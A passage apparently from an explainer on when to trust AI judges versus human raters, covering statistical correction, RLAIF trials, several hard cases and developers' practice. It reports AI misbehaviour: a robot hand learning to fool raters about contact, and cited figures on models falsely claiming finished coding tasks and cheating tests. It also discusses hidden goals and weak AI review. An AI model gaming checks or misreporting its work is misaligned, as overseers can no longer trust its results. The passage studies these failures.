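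$$\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.17 - 0.11^2}{500} \approx 0.00034$$

where 0.17 is the share of the 500 replies on which the AI judge and the labels disagree. The margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. The 500 human labels alone would give 61 per cent with a margin of 4.3 points, so the AI ratings are worth about 200 extra labels. The AI judge's own figure of 71 per cent has a margin of only 0.9 points, which makes it look like the most reliable of the three, although it is 11 points too high.

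A poor judge can make the simple version of this method less precise than the human labels alone. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) used a refinement that gives the AI ratings less weight when they follow the human labels less closely, and no weight when they don't follow them at all. They tested it on 16,000 comparisons of 20 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Adding ratings from GPT-4o mini made the results as precise as 20 to 25 per cent more human votes would have. For image classifiers, the gain was about 50 per cent. These gains are useful but well below the theoretical limit.

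The labelled sample has to be representative of everything the AI judge rates. Routing sends people only the cases the judge is unsure about, where it probably makes more mistakes than usual, so a developer can't simply use those labels to correct the judge's average. The developer can reweight the labels to allow for this, or label a separate random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to model rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

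*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, helps only if people don't share the preference. In one set of summaries, human quality scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting the judge for length made it worse at picking out the best summaries. A developer therefore needs human labels even to decide whether a judge's preference counts as a bias.

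Newly released models are a problem because nobody has labelled their answers yet. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses human votes on older models to estimate an automatic rater's likely error on a new one, and tests this on 280,737 comparisons of 74 models from Arena. The method gives a quick first estimate while human votes accumulate, but it assumes that the rater's errors on the new model are similar to its errors on the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that judges did worse on newer models' answers, which is a reason to check that assumption.

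### What happened when researchers trained on both?

In the best-known direct trial, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained small PaLM 2 models to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. Some reward models learned from human comparisons and others from the choices of a much larger PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' outputs with those of a model that had only learned to imitate good answers, or rated each reply as harmless or harmful.

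| Training | Summaries preferred to the imitation model's | Helpful replies preferred to the imitation model's | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the results of AI feedback 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful conversation. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, and the researchers estimated that it cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback. Mixing the two gave no improvement over human feedback alone, though the researchers thought other ways of mixing them might.

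People made all the final judgments, so the trial shows that AI feedback could win human approval as well as human feedback did. We can't tell from it which kind of training made the summaries more accurate, because mistakes the evaluators missed wouldn't have counted against a summary.

Lee and colleagues also had an AI judge score each new answer during training, without a reward model in between. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the imitation model's 74 per cent of the time. Scoring answers directly avoids relying on a reward model to extend old comparisons to new kinds of answer, a step at which human feedback may lose much of its value. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, report that conventional reward models trained on human preferences generalize poorly to unfamiliar inputs, and that strong AI judges that reason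 before answering do better without extra training. Such judges are expensive to run, so they recommend using them only when the reward model is uncertain. These findings are a problem for the argument from human priors, because a developer may collect human approval on the grounds that people handle new cases well, then train a reward model on it that handles them worse than an AI judge.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested what happens when human preferences come from one setting and the model has to work in another. They trained models to summarise news using human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, and compared this with training on artificial preferences for news, made by assuming that a stronger model's summary was always better than the original one. With direct preference optimisation,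 a common training method, a Llama model's news summaries beat the human-written ones at most 68.5 per cent of the time without the artificial preferences and 78.5 per cent with them. The artificial preferences also made the model's outputs much less varied.

An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, decided these comparisons. The researchers checked it against people on a question-answering task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. They didn't report such a check for the summaries, where an AI judge might favour those that resemble a strong model's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, another 2026 paper, gives an idea of how much the choice of judge can matter. A majority of AI judges preferred its trained model in 63.3 per cent of cases and the original model in 13.3 per cent. A majority of people preferred the trained model in 50.7 per cent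 and the original in 8.7 per cent. The AI judges reported more wins mainly because people declared more ties. When ties are excluded, the trained model won about 83 per cent of the time with the AI judges and 85 per cent with people. The human test was small, and its annotators weren't experts.

Some newer methods send only selected items to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label all the comparisons and trained a reward model on those labels. They used the reward model's scores on its own training examples to help identify labels that were probably wrong. People relabelled those examples, and the researchers repeated the process with the corrected data. On two standard datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort. Models trained on the resulting data did better on later tasks than models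 trained on human labels alone.

This suggests that careful selection can make a mixture work where Lee and colleagues' simpler one didn't. However, the method aimed to match the original human labels at a fifteenth of the price, so it would also reproduce any weakness for flattery that the original raters shared. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also found that using human labels to correct for an AI judge's bias during training works better than pooling human and AI labels.

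None of these trials meets the stricter test for training. To meet it, researchers would have to train one model on human approval and another on an AI judge's, then compare them on cases where independent records establish the answer and where training could have taught a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Seven cases

A mathematical proof written in a formal language is the easiest case, because a program can check every step. The program's result should outrank the judgment of a person or an AI judge, even when both disagree with it. But the program can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and a missing condition can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. An AI judge may be good at spotting such a gap, but the person who posed the problem decides what they were asking.

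The best judge of a factual claim is usually whoever has the right record to check it against. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) had two Gemini models grade the same 1,176 answers with the correct answers in front of them. The models agreed on 97.6 per cent. When the researchers checked the 28 disagreements, they found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15 and the more expensive one in 13. Both models may have made the same mistakes on some answers where they agreed, but there is little reason to pay people for this kind of grading when an answer key is available.

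Without an answer key, the rule favours the AI judge where it is confident and well tested, and otherwise people with access to evidence. It doesn't favour laypeople on specialised subjects, where Recchia and colleagues' participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* suggests that human experts should decide what information a good answer must contain, and that a model should then check large numbers of answers for it. Like Shi and colleagues, it also suggests that people form their own view before seeing the AI judge's.

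A developer evaluating a generated video should choose the judge separately for each question. People should outrank current AI judges on whether a hand is touching a cup or whether an object has vanished behind a box. A simulator or a measurement should outrank both on momentum, energy and the length of a robot's arm. In training, the developer should check even human judgments of contact with a second camera angle or a sensor, because the simulated robot hand learned to make raters think it was touching an object when it wasn't.

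When a user is in distress, sending a dangerous reply does far more harm than holding back a safe one. If either a person or an AI judge thinks a reply could put someone in danger, that warning should by default be enough to hold the reply back, even if the other thinks it is safe. The exception is a judge whose warnings are so rarely right that they fall below the threshold. Lubrano and colleagues' results don't show whether a human rater would read such users any better than an AI judge. Silence can also hurt someone in distress, so a user whose reply is held back should get a cautious reply or contact with trained help instead.

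The user's immediate approval is a weak signal for training such replies, because people approve of flattery. A clinician who later learns how users fared would be a better source, because Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires that kind of feedback.

When values conflict, the rule applies only to the factual part of the question, such as whether an AI judge has correctly predicted what a group of people would accept. The people concerned have authority over the rest. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, for example about which comments are toxic, developers should train and evaluate it on those users' judgments. Disagreement about how many times a name appears in a document is noise to correct, but disagreement about whether a remark is sexist may reflect real differences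 in belief and experience that a majority vote would discard.

They also warn against making raters agree by giving them increasingly detailed rules. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this when rating violence on television. Their raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. An AI judge could apply rules like these perfectly and still give ratings that don't match anyone's opinion.

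A long agent task raises several kinds of question. Logs can show whether the agent ran the tests it says it ran. This matters because, according to developers' system cards cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45 per cent of the time. The person who gave the instructions has the final say on what they authorised. If an action is dangerous, a credible warning from either the human or the AI judge should stop the agent while someone investigates.

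Alignment research is a harder case because often neither judge has shown that it can recognise a correct conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* covers research tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a more advanced model. The paper argues that after training on human approval, the remaining errors would mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI reviewers may share training data, and sometimes weights, with the system that wrote the research, so their agreement is weak evidence too.

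Shared assumptions also make it hard to combine the results. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten papers each halve the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the probability is about 10 per cent. A reviewer who correctly approved each paper but treated them as independent would underestimate the probability by a factor of about 100.

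In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but the paper warns that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before that happens. It suggests studying human and AI reviewers on finished research projects whose results are known but too recent to be in the models' training data. Such studies would supply the reference labels the rule needs. Until their results are available, a developer shouldn't treat either judge's approval as enough to release a system that could do serious damage.

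### What do developers do now?

Developers already use AI judges at every stage of model development. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing models, training reward models, filtering synthetic training data and other post-training uses. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat the AI judge's verdicts as correct or make rough corrections, such as averaging over several prompts. Better corrections can take little human labelling; *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) improved on raw AI judgments with between 20 and 320 labelled examples.

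In Google DeepMind's published strategy, Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI systems at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore intend to use AI abilities for oversight alongside human overseers. Anthropic already uses both experts and models to review its systems' behaviour, and has Claude rank possible responses for training.

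Purely human evaluation is hard to sustain. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of how well models handle executives' decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best method for such open-ended tasks. But it acknowledges that adding newer models will become increasingly difficult, because the experts who judged the first ones won't stay available and new experts would give different scores.

Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to build better judges by combining people and AI. It has $7 million from Coefficient Giving for its first year and a pledge of $4 million more. Its founders think most oversight research uses models in place of human judges, partly because models are faster and cheaper, and so neglects what people could add. They expect people's strengths to complement AI's for many years, but to become harder to use as AI systems improve.

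For its first six months, Sampura plans to focus on judges that assess conversations and agents' actions, whether those judges are people, models or both. It intends to maintain a leaderboard covering problems such as cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions. Later, it wants AI companies to use the judges in training, evaluation and monitoring, possibly after outside evaluators have tested them. It also plans to work on the instructions that judges follow, because even a perfect judge would reward the wrong behaviour if its instructions were incomplete.

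A leaderboard needs reference labels too, and reasonable people will disagree about when someone depends too much on an AI companion. If researchers keep adjusting judges to raise their scores, the judges may also learn any mistakes in the labels. To tell whether a higher score means a better judge, Sampura would need new cases labelled by people who didn't help write the first set.
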